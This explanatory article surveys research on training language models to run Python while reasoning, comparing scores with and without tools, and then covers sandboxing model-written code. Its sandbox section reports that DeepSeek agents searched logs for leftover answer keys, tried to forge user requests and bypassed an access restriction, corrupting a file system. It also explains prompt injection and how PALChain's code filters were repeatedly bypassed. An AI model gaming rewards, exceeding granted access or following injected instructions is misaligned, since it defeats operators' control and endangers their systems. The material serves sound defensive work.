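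Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their 30-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning and found that the amount of fine-tuning mattered. After one pass through the data, the model called Python constantly, but the calls did little to help. After eight passes, its calls contributed to the solution. After sixteen, its single-attempt score was higher still, but it had started to copy irrelevant features of the teacher's text, such as its length. Reinforcement learning worked only from the eight-pass version and collapsed from the other two, so the version with the highest score beforehand was not the best starting point.

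Training was also unstable afterwards. Interpreter output adds text to the model's input that the model would not have written, which seems to make its next tokens harder to train on. Training collapsed when each batch of attempts was reused for four updates, but was stable with one update per batch. Cheng and colleagues did not reward the model for calling Python. They relied instead on 4,325 very hard problems, each in one version with Python and one without.

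| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, words only | 88.8% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| Trained model, words only | 89.2% | 81.7% | 71.0% |
| Trained model, with Python | 99.2% | 92.5% | 82.5% |

The two trained rows use identical weights, so the 11.5-point difference between them on BeyondAIME comes from access to Python at test time. Training also raised the score without Python by 5.1 points on that benchmark. This is some evidence that the trained model hasn't become worse at working without Python, which would inflate the 11.5-point figure. Without Python, the 4-billion-parameter version also improved on BeyondAIME after training, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 82.5% to 79.2%.

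### Where the code belongs

In most of these methods, the model alternates between words and code. In THINC, a method by Hwang and colleagues, the model writes a short plan in words, and everything after it is code and output, with any further reasoning in the comments. For example, one AIME 2026 problem is to find how many integers up to 100 equal $a + b + ab$ for two different positive integers $a$ and $b$. In its plan, the model rewrites the expression as $(a+1)(b+1) - 1$. A program then counts 70 such integers, and four more programs check the count in different ways.

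Hwang and colleagues collected 12,200 solutions in this format from a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on them. This taught the model the format but lowered its average over five contests to 48.1%, from the 62.6% it scored when simply offered Python. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem then taught it to solve problems in the format, raising its average to 78.1%.

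The nearest comparison is ASTER-4B, which has the same base model and similar training but mixes words and code throughout. It averaged 73.8% and made 11.1 calls per problem, compared with 6.1 for THINC. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the format, but the 95% confidence intervals of the two averages overlap. Hwang and colleagues didn't train a version without Python, so THINC's gain over the original model combines the effects of the teacher's solutions, the reinforcement learning and the interpreter.

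They also report that 99.2% of THINC's final answers rest on interpreter output, compared with 88.4% for ReTool, meaning that the answer appears in the output of at least one program. THINC's format makes this likely, because the model can work only in code once it has written its plan. An answer counts even if the program is wrong, so the program that halved Mohamed's current age instead of his earlier one would count too.

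THINC still reached the correct answer in about two-thirds of attempts in which its first three programs all crashed. ASTER did so in 52.1% of attempts after a single crash, and less often after more. The comparison is imperfect because each model fails on different problems. Hwang and colleagues had removed every solution with an error from the fine-tuning data, so THINC must have learned much of its ability to recover during reinforcement learning.

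*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model control when its code runs. Normally, the software executes a code block as soon as the model closes it, so a model that has only defined a function for later use gets an empty result in the middle of its reasoning. Under the paper's method, IH-GRPO, the software holds code blocks until the model writes a separate signal to execute, then joins them and runs them together. The model can define a function, reason in words and add more code before running any of it.

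The training objective also includes an extra term. In an ordinary model, the signal to execute is one token competing with every other token in the vocabulary. The extra term makes training behave as if the model first decided whether to execute or continue, and chose a word only if it continued. This allows the decision to be made without running a second model. A version that used an external controller scored lower.

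The experiments test delayed execution and the change in training objective separately. On Qwen3-8B, averaged over six math benchmarks, an existing method called SimpleTIR scored 62.0% with immediate execution and 63.8% with delayed execution. IH-GRPO, which differs from the delayed version only in the training objective, scored 66.3%. Delayed execution alone doesn't always help. With another training method, DAPO, it raised the 8B model's average by about three points but lowered the averages of the 1.7B and 4B models.

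### A small test with a calculator

Xu and Wang's study is much smaller, but its design makes the separate effects easier to see. In their version of Countdown, a model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, it can use 99, 11, 46 and 48 to reach 44 by calculating (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). They trained one version of a model without a calculator and another with one, then tested both on 1,024 new problems. The table gives the share solved on a single attempt.

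| Training | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| Fine-tuning and 100 steps of reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 56.6% |

The calculator adds 9.4 points after fine-tuning and 6.0 after reinforcement learning, while reinforcement learning adds more than 20 points with or without the calculator. Xu and Wang put the calculator's benefit at roughly 10 points, but for reinforcement learning that figure comes from comparing 200 steps with a calculator to 100 without. Even with equal numbers of steps, training took 9.21 hours with the calculator and 5.73 without.

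The fine-tuning comparison mixes the effect of the calculator with the effect of better training solutions. To build the calculator examples, Xu and Wang found arithmetic mistakes in the original solutions, corrected them, and inserted calculator calls at those points.

During reinforcement learning, the average number of calculator calls rose from below one per attempt to about one, although only the final answer earned a reward. Many of these calls may be checks. In the solution Xu and Wang print for the problem with 99, 11, 46 and 48, the model works out the expression in words and uses the calculator only to confirm it. The hard part of such a task is often finding the combination, which a calculator can't do.

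### Does this training reduce invented runs?

None of these papers measures how often a model fabricates execution before and after training. They measure accuracy, and most of their rewards depend only on the final answer. Under those rewards, a model that invents a program's output and still answers correctly scores as well as one that ran the program. Training with an interpreter should still discourage invention indirectly, since real output is more often correct, but that incentive is absent when the model has no interpreter.

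Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking only on solutions that used tools, then tested it without an interpreter. Its score on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its responses hit the length limit. In one of these, the model had to find the smallest positive integer that can't be written as a sum or difference of a given number of powers of two. It wrote a Python program to test whether four powers can make 31, invented the output `False`, and based its argument on that result. The real output would have been `True`, because 16 + 16 − 2 + 1 = 31. The model kept writing programs and inventing results until it fell into a loop of more than 1,500 repetitions and ran out of tokens.

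This supports one proposed explanation for o3's invented runs, that the model had learned to work with tools and then had to work without them. The evidence is limited because Cheng and colleagues describe the behaviour from examples and don't report how often it occurred. They also observed it after fine-tuning on recordings, and reinforcement learning may have a different effect.

Adding solutions written in words to the fine-tuning data brought the score without tools back to 49.0% and cut the share of responses that hit the limit to 19%. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with the full recipe, including reinforcement learning on problems without Python, scored 58.5% in words, above the original. The higher accuracy suggests that the model invents fewer outputs, but it could also have improved in other ways.

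Wang, Wang and colleagues come closest to a measurement. They examined 768 responses from Qwen3-8B, using GPT-5.5 to classify them and checking a tenth by hand. With immediate execution, 4.98% of responses reached a wrong answer after an unexpected interpreter result interrupted the model and it continued with invented output. With delayed execution, 0.68% did. So the way the software returns results can affect how often a model invents them. But the model had an interpreter available in both conditions, and the figures count only inventions that followed an interruption and led to a wrong answer.

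## Checking whether the interpreter improves the reasoning

Training can teach a model to call Python on almost every problem, but frequent calls don't show that it reasons better. A higher score doesn't show this either, because an interpreter can help a model reach more right answers while its arguments for them get worse.

### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest fair test uses one model and one set of problems, and changes only whether the model can run code. Cheng and colleagues come close to this by giving their trained models each problem eight times with Python and eight times without, allowing up to 80,000 tokens per attempt in both cases. Many other comparisons change something else too. Lin and Xu, for example, compared a model trained with Python to one without that training.

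An equal token limit leaves out the time that programs take to run, so it doesn't quite equalize the budgets of the versions with and without code. A limit on total time would include running time. The fairer limit depends on whether the price of tokens or the wait for answers matters more to the user. If the software lets a model replace a failed program several times, the version without code should get the same chance to start again.

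Small tests are also noisy. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and testers run each of $n$ problems $k$ times, the standard error of the average score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{k}\Bigr)}$$

where the bar means an average over the problems. More runs per problem shrink only the second term. The first term depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty, and only more problems reduce its effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, gives an example. Anthropic ran 70 scientific tasks ten times each and still had a standard error of about four points, because a given model solved two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. Giving both versions the same problems removes some of this noise, since a hard problem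 lowers both scores.

Finally, the testers have to score the argument separately from the answer. A program can compare a final number with the answer key, but it can't check whether the preceding steps support that number.

### Scores with and without tools

The table gives published scores from late 2025 and 2026. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, and ArXivMath takes its problems from the abstracts of new research papers. The figures for Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's card. R&D World (2026) collected those for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview from their developers' documents, and the AIME figures come from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The Qwen3 models are the ones Cheng and colleagues trained. The last column shows the share of errors that the tools removed, which is the gain in score divided by the error rate without tools.

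| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 41.4% | 52.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.6% | 63.6% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 60.9% | 65.0% | 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | ArXivMath, June 2026 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 29% |
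| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AIME 2025 | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | IMOAnswerBench | 72.3% | 80.3% | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | APEX 2025 | 0.0% | 16.7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | IMOAnswerBench | 61.0% | 68.9% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | APEX 2025 | 5.6% | 13.9% | 9% |

The Qwen3 rows are the best evidence about code execution because Python was the only tool. IMOAnswerBench and APEX 2025 both contain olympiad-level problems, and most open models score near zero on APEX.

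On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's tools included web search as well as code execution, so the gain from tools doesn't show what code contributed. Between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1, the score without tools rose by about four points, while the score with tools barely changed. The newer model may know more of what it would otherwise have looked up. Anthropic also blocks websites that discuss the exam and marks an answer wrong if the model found it on one, so changes to these precautions could affect the score with tools. Scores for different companies' models are harder to compare, since companies often copy each other's published scores instead of rerunning the tests, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* acknowledges.

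The ArXivMath gain is tiny. Anthropic ran each of the 49 problems four times, and the two percentages correspond to 179 and 184 correct answers out of 196. The five extra correct answers could have come from as few as two problems. The model's training data may also include some of the abstracts, which would leave less room for the tools to raise the score.

Strong models can no longer gain much from code on AIME 2025. Gemini 3 Pro gained five points, the most it could. AIME 2026 is also becoming too easy to show a large gain in strong models. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scores 89.2% on it without tools, according to Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B* page, although the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B scores 42.5% and still has plenty of room to improve. Even FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, leaves little room, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score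 of 98%.

### A right answer without a proof

Suppose that $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are non-negative numbers that add up to 4, and the problem is to find the smallest possible value of

$$S = \frac{a}{b^3+4} + \frac{b}{c^3+4} + \frac{c}{d^3+4} + \frac{d}{a^3+4}$$

A model with an interpreter can try every combination in steps of 0.1:

```python
def S(a, b, c, d):
    return a/(b**3+4) + b/(c**3+4) + c/(d**3+4) + d/(a**3+4)

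points = [(i/10, j/10, k/10, (40-i-j-k)/10)
          for i in range(41)
          for j in range(41-i)
          for k in range(41-i-j)]
print(len(points), round(min(S(*p) for p in points), 6))
```

This prints `12341 0.666667`. The minimum occurs at points such as $a = b = 2$ and $c = d = 0$, where $S$ is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. That is the right answer, but the program tested only 12,341 of infinitely many points, so the search doesn't rule out a lower value between them. With steps of 4/3, the same search would have missed these points and found a minimum of about 0.725.

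A proof has to cover every point. The average of three non-negative numbers is never less than the cube root of their product. Applied to $b^3/2$, $b^3/2$ and 4, this gives $b^3 + 4 \ge 3b^2$, and therefore

$$\frac{a}{b^3+4} = \frac{a}{4} - \frac{ab^3}{4(b^3+4)} \ge \frac{a}{4} - \frac{ab}{12}$$

The other three terms work the same way. Adding all four gives

$$S \ge 1 - \frac{(a+c)(b+d)}{12}$$

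Since $a + c$ and $b + d$ add up to 4, their product is at most 4, so $S$ is at least 2/3. The program could have helped to find this argument, because it shows that the minimum occurs where some of the variables equal 2. Since $b^3/2$ equals 4 exactly when $b$ is 2, this suggests how to split up $b^3 + 4$.

The problem is an example in *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), a study of how models use code on competition math. With an interpreter, the model tried several patterns and some random points, found nothing below 2/3, and declared 2/3 the global minimum. Without one, it looked for critical points inside the region and then examined the boundary. The paper's shortened version of that solution considers only the symmetric critical point, so it isn't a complete proof either, but the model did try to deal with the whole region.

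### Tool-induced myopia

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this pattern tool-induced myopia. A model with a tool narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. It may treat a numerical check as a guarantee or stop as soon as the code returns a plausible result. Using code for exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also gives the necessary derivation.

To measure it, they had a language model select 1,679 competition problems for which Python was useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them with and without an interpreter. They measured the share of correct final answers. For solutions with a correct answer, they also measured how many steps of a reference solution were missing, whether GPT-5 judged the solution with or without the interpreter better reasoned, and how a smaller model trained to spot faulty steps scored each step.

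| Model | Correct answers, without → with | Missing steps, without → with | Comparisons won with tool | Problems on which it ran code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% | 25.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% | 73.7% |
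| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% | 99.8% |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers with the interpreter, and all seven left out more steps. But the judge preferred the solutions written with the interpreter for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy improved most, so the evidence is more mixed than the paper's claim that reasoning "consistently deteriorates". The step scores fell for six of the seven models, but GPT-4.1-mini also scored far above GPT-5, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that step scorers handle long reasoning badly.

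Running code can't fully explain the result for GPT-4.1-mini, which ran code on only 16.4% of the problems. If the versions with and without the tool were evenly matched whenever no code ran, the version with the tool would have won 41.8% of the comparisons even if it lost every one in which it ran code. It actually won 41.4%. Unless it used code much more often on the problems it got right, some of the difference must come from merely having the tool available, which also lowered the accuracy of Cheng and colleagues' untrained models.

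On problems that a model answered correctly both with and without the tool, GPT-5 as judge found more logical errors with the tool for all seven models, and more unsupported assumptions for six. Arithmetic errors fell for only four. The gap in reasoning quality generally widened as the number of tool calls rose, though this may be partly because models make more calls on harder problems. Longer or more complicated programs were not associated with more missing steps.

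Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model. In each of these, the answer was correct, the automatic scorer had flagged steps, many steps were missing, and the judge had preferred the version without code. They found myopia in 38 of the 70 solutions (54.3%). The rate among all solutions is presumably much lower. Solutions from weaker models often contained revealing phrases such as "one numerically finds", while those from GPT-5 tended to substitute code output for a missing derivation without mentioning it.

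The first of two remedies tried on GPT-4.1 adds an instruction after the problem to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-4.1 with the tool then won 52.7% of comparisons against the version without it, up from 45.6%, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, which removed most of the interpreter's benefit.

The second remedy is direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of solutions to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. GPT-4.1 wrote the better solutions with the added instruction, and made the worse ones by rewriting part of each to rely on code output and skip steps. After this training, the model won 58.2% of comparisons, and its missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Its accuracy was 27.6%, only about six more correct answers in 1,000 than before, so the gain is in the arguments.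 However, the step scores fell from 85.9% to 83.3%. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on the stronger models of 2026.

### Code that comes too late, and results the model rejects

Some models write code only to confirm an argument they have already finished. Qwen3-30B-Thinking did this in the counting problem and answered 75 instead of 88. Cheng and colleagues' trained model used the same counting formula but ran code at each stage and built on the results, and it got 88.

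Calling the interpreter more often doesn't help if the model can't use it well. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-Instruct access to Python without training it further, the model averaged 1.4 calls per problem on BeyondAIME and its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 39.5%.

A model can also get a correct result and reject it. In an example from *When to Trust Tools?*, the problem is to find the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point on the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. Writing $u$ for $x^2$, the squared distance is

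$$u + \Bigl(\frac{u}{2} - 9\Bigr)^2 = \frac{u^2}{4} - 8u + 81$$

which is smallest at $u = 16$, where it equals 17. The program returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in words and answered 18.

The study used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions by models trained to use Python. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the program's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. For every combination of model and test, the model ignored correct output in at least 15% of its errors. A program can also be wrong, as the one that returned 75 was, so always trusting the output isn't the solution.

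The proposed remedy, adaptive tool trust calibration, estimates from the code whether its result deserves trust. The software takes the highest probability that the model gave to any token at each of the $n$ positions in the program, and combines these probabilities as

$$C = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max p(c_i)\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

One uncertain token lowers this score considerably. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.62, while their ordinary average is 0.7. If $C$ reaches a chosen threshold, the software adds an instruction for the model to accept the output and answer. Otherwise, the added instruction is to reconsider the reasoning and code using the output.

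Across eight models, this raised average accuracy on five math tests by 4.1 to 7.5 points without any training. The 32-billion-parameter ReTool model improved most, from 61.7% to 69.2%. But a model can write the wrong program with high confidence. The program that halved Mohamed's current age instead of his earlier age is short and ordinary, so it might well get a high score.

### Failed calls that pile up

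When a program crashes, its code and error message stay in the text the model reads. *PRUNETIR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) counted these failures in Qwen3-8B's attempts at AIME 2024. Attempts with a wrong answer contained 14.6 failed calls on average, and those with a correct answer contained 2.0. The medians were 4 and 1, so a few attempts with very many failed calls account for much of the gap. When the model fixed an error, it usually did so within a few turns, and if an error lasted longer, the model tended to get stuck.

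Hard problems could cause both the crashes and the wrong answers. To find out whether the crashes themselves do harm, Zhang, Song and colleagues changed how the software handles them. Once the model fixes a program, the software deletes the failed versions and their error messages. If two further attempts don't fix it, the software deletes the whole sequence of attempts and errors, and the model writes a new call from the point before the first error. If this happens twice in a row, the software prompts the model to continue without the tool for a while.

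Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, and its average number of calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2. On BeyondAIME, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 35.4%. These results support the idea that old errors interfere with later reasoning, although the model also benefits from fresh starts. The paper reports that the text the model carries forward shrank by 17.4% on AIME 2024, but that figure excludes the deleted attempts, so it doesn't show that the model generated less text overall.

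### Signs of effective use

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues looked for behaviours that distinguish good use of an interpreter. They compared three models of similar size on a set of symbolic problems, on which Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 10.3%. A language model labelled the behaviours in each response. Qwen3 checked intermediate results and worked backward from the goal in at least 96% of its responses, more often than the other two models did. It abandoned a failed approach and tried another in 44% of its responses, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5 and 7% for Llama. All three models commonly broke problems into smaller goals, so this behaviour is little help in predicting how well a model will do.

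With only three models, these habits could be by-products of better training. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 add the habits to the solutions used for fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the average score on three math tests rose from 44.7% to 49.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.6% to 52.8% for its coding version. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 74.0% to 65.6%, even though the model showed the intended habits. After fine-tuning, its responses were much shorter and used words such as "wait" and "check" less often, so the training may have disrupted reasoning that already worked.

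Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label the main purpose of the code in their 30-billion-parameter model's successful solutions. Exploration, such as working out small cases to guess a pattern, was more common than exact arithmetic. Exploration is a good way to find an answer, but it can lead to myopia if the model finds a pattern and stops without proving it.

### When a correct answer is enough

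Many people who ask a model to calculate something want a correct answer and don't need a proof. For them, an interpreter that raises o4-mini's accuracy from 45.1% to 64.4% is a clear improvement, even if the solutions leave out more steps.

This is reasonable when something other than the argument supports the answer. A program that checks every case in a finite set is itself a proof if the program is correct. THINC's program for counting integers up to 100 is an example. Some answers are also easy to check. Nobody needs to know how a model factored a large number, because multiplying the factors shows whether they are right. A rough estimate may also be good enough when a small error wouldn't change the decision.

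It isn't enough when the answer is a claim about untested cases, or when a student needs to learn the method. The difference also matters more in ordinary use than on a benchmark, because a benchmark has an answer key. An engineer who needs an upper limit on the load on a structure doesn't have one, and a search over 12,341 combinations doesn't rule out a higher load between two of them.

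## Choosing where the code runs so that it cannot escape

Code that gives the right answer can still damage the machine it runs on. Before the model writes any code, a developer has to choose that machine and how to isolate the code from the rest of it.

### Where harmful code comes from

Some code does harm by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform where the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains and tests its agents, models that work through a task by calling tools repeatedly. One agent searched every file on its system for a piece of text and crashed the kernel when the search reached a special file that triggered a kernel bug. In a security exercise, another agent was supposed to send attack commands to a separate test machine, but it ran them in its own container and crashed the kernel there.

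A user can also ask for harmful code. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security framework for agents that manage server clusters, covers the case of an employee with few permissions who tries to get an agent to do things the employee isn't allowed to do.

The request can also come from someone who never talks to the model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page, a support ticket or a log file. Models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data, so the model may write code that carries out the attacker's instructions.

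Finally, a model can pick up harmful behaviour in training. Rewarding a model for correct final answers also rewards it for finding the answer key. Huang and colleagues report that agents searched the platform's logs for leftover answers and tried to forge requests from the user. After DeepSeek restricted access to those files, one agent tried to bypass the restriction and corrupted the file system, which then shut down.

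Developers often can't tell from a program which of these causes produced it. Published threat models, which set out what an attacker can do, don't depend on the cause. Podala Narasimha assumes that after a successful injection the attacker controls every tool the agent calls, and concludes that "the model is not a security boundary". *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever made it hostile. Better training may make harmful code rarer, but the sandbox still has to contain such code when it appears. Developers should therefore treat all generated code as untrusted, even when it comes from a well-aligned model.

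Many users still run coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in one. The respondents came mostly from Prasakis's own professional and university networks, so the figure is only a rough indication.

### The lesson of PALChain

PALChain implements PAL, Gao and colleagues' method, in LangChain, a popular open-source framework for building applications on language models. It ran the model's program inside the application's process. A process is a running program together with its memory and permissions, so the generated code had the same access as the application. A program to calculate Kody's age could have opened any file available to the application or read any password in its memory.

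In July 2023, GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) recorded that an attacker could use PALChain to execute arbitrary code. LangChain's fix was to inspect each program and refuse certain operations. NVD's *CVE-2023-44467 Detail* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows that by October attackers could bypass this check, and that LangChain addressed the problem in version 0.0.306. CSA Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* (2024), a government alert, describes this second flaw as a prompt injection vulnerability and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists a third flaw that bypassed the second fix. LangChain fixed this third flaw in version 0.0.52 of its separate package for experimental features.

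All three repairs relied on a list of what a program must not do. Python offers many ways to reach the same operation, and an attacker needs only one that the list misses. The missing control was a boundary outside the application's process.

LangChain's *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains* also calls sandboxing Python "a very hard problem" and tells developers to set up the sandbox outside the process that runs the package. A later change, *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*, makes developers turn on the `allow_dangerous_code` setting before PALChain will run anything. The setting warns developers about the risk but doesn't sandbox the code.

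### What separates the code from the machine

A program can do arithmetic in its own memory, but to open a file, start another program or contact another computer, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Even the two-line multiplication program makes one when it prints 452009644. The boundaries in the table differ mainly in which system calls they let through and which software handles them. The third column lists the parts that an attacker would have to defeat.

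| Boundary | Shared with the host | Trusted parts | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-level restrictions | Process, memory, permissions, kernel | The filter and the language's runtime | Very little | Catching accidents inside a stronger sandbox |
| Operating-system filters (seccomp, Landlock, AppArmor) | Kernel, and any files the rules allow | The kernel and the rules | A few milliseconds, and rules to maintain | Frequent short commands on a developer's computer |
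| Containers | Kernel | The kernel, the container software and its settings | Slower start, and images to manage | Ordinary software work on many sandboxes at once |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Kernel, through fewer system calls | gVisor and the part of the kernel it uses | Slower system calls, some incompatible software | Untrusted code in an existing container system |
| WebAssembly | Kernel, through functions the runtime supplies | The runtime and those functions | Software needs a special build | Small, self-contained calculations |
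| MicroVMs (Firecracker, Kata) | Hardware and virtualization software | That software and the processor | More memory than containers | Hostile code, or code from many customers |
| Full virtual machines | Hardware and virtualization software | That software, usually with more virtual devices | The most memory and processing | Android, desktop programs, graphics |
| Hardware-separated supervision (Airlock) | Hardware and firmware | The processor, its firmware and a supervising virtual machine | Special hardware and slower networking | Agents with valuable access, or a host that may be compromised |

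### Boundaries that keep the host's kernel

Seccomp is a Linux feature that lets a process block chosen system calls for itself and any program it starts. Landlock lets a process give up access to files and network ports. Neither requires administrator rights. AppArmor enforces a profile that an administrator has written. DeepSeek uses AppArmor to protect certain files and communication channels even from code that runs as root, the administrator account, inside the sandbox.

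Wang and Zheng (2026) built *Sandlock*, a tool for AI agents that combines seccomp and Landlock. It passes fixed rules, such as which folders a program may read, to the kernel before the program starts. For decisions that depend on what the program does later, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process that can allow the call, refuse it or carry it out itself.

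For requests such as network connections, the supervisor copies the details, checks the copy and performs the operation from it. If it let the kernel carry out the original request instead, the program might change that request after the check. If Sandlock can't enforce a rule safely, it refuses the operation. It can also redirect a program's file changes to a separate area, so that the developer can review them before keeping or discarding them.

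Wang and Zheng timed `/bin/echo`, a command that prints a line of text, on a workstation with an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. The median time over 20 runs, after a warm-up, was about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock, of which Sandlock added about 5. In a new Docker container, the median was 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. Fifty short commands from an agent would take about 0.3 seconds with Sandlock and about 13 seconds with a new container for each. On the same machine, the Redis database ran as fast under Sandlock as without it, within measurement noise, and at about 76% of that speed in Docker.

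Sandlock also passed ten checks that it enforces its rules, such as refusing to read a file outside the permitted folders. The checks show that the rules work as intended, but not how well the rules withstand an attacker who looks for a flaw. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

Code inside a container can't ordinarily see the rest of the machine's files and processes, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let it escape. The code may not need a kernel flaw to do damage if the container has administrator privileges or access to the host's folders. Podala Narasimha's more restricted example sandbox runs as an ordinary user, has no special privileges, can't change its system files and receives no credential for the cluster.

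gVisor puts another layer in front of the host's kernel. It is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, handles the container's system calls itself and makes fewer and simpler requests to the host. A program that exploits a flaw in gVisor's handling of a call still has to get past the host's kernel. Podala Narasimha notes that gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls, and Wang and Zheng add that some build tools depend on details that it may not reproduce. A simulation that computes for a minute and prints one number should lose little speed, while installing a package with thousands of small files could take noticeably longer. gVisor has flaws of its own. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, cite earlier research that found vulnerabilities in its network code.

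WebAssembly is a compact format for programs, originally designed for web browsers. Its runtime gives a program a block of memory and prevents it from reading or writing outside that block. The program can't make system calls directly and can call only the outside functions that the runtime supplies. For the multiplication, the runtime needs to supply only a function that prints text.

Prasakis groups WebAssembly with language-level isolation because the boundary is in the runtime. WebAssembly is still much stronger than PALChain's filter, because a WebAssembly program starts with no access and the developer adds what it needs. PALChain gave the program the application's full access and then tried to block the dangerous parts. However, developers need versions of Python and its libraries built for WebAssembly, and some scientific packages may not have one. A function the developer supplies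 can also grant too much access, for example by opening any file on the host.

### Giving the code its own kernel

A program in a microVM makes its system calls to the microVM's own guest kernel. The guest kernel reaches disks and networks through a virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that imitates a few hardware devices. Code that takes over the guest kernel must still exploit a flaw in the monitor or in the host's virtualization to escape.

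Firecracker creates and manages microVMs. Kata Containers puts a group of containers inside a lightweight virtual machine, so developers can keep their existing container tools. According to Prasakis, Amazon uses Firecracker for its Lambda and Fargate services, and commercial agent sandboxes such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use microVMs. The sandboxes built into coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex use lighter isolation.

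Published start-up times don't show how much slower a microVM is. Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights, but they give no test conditions. Huang and colleagues instead report that Firecracker starts more slowly than containers, but they give no times. A developer for whom a tenth of a second matters will have to measure start-up times with the images and hardware that the application will use.

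A full virtual machine provides a more complete computer than a microVM does and can run an operating system other than Linux. DeepSeek uses QEMU, a general-purpose virtual machine monitor, to run Android. Both kinds of machine have their own kernels, but a full virtual machine isn't necessarily safer, because its extra virtual devices give an attacker more code to search for flaws. The main reason to choose a full virtual machine is that the software won't run in anything smaller.

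### DeepSeek's four kinds of sandbox

DSec shows how these choices work out when one organisation needs several of them. One unit of the platform has about 160 servers and runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 at the same time. The team that submits a task chooses one of four backends:

- **FnCall** runs short tasks, such as compiling a program or marking a solution to a coding problem, in containers that are already running. This avoids the cost of starting a container for every call.
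- **Containers** handle most software engineering and general tool use. They start quickly, run ordinary Linux software and fit on a server in large numbers.
- **Firecracker microVMs** handle security tasks and tasks in which an agent operates a computer. DeepSeek accepts higher memory use and a slower start for a stronger boundary that still runs Linux software.
- **Full virtual machines** run Android, graphics and other software that needs a complete operating system.

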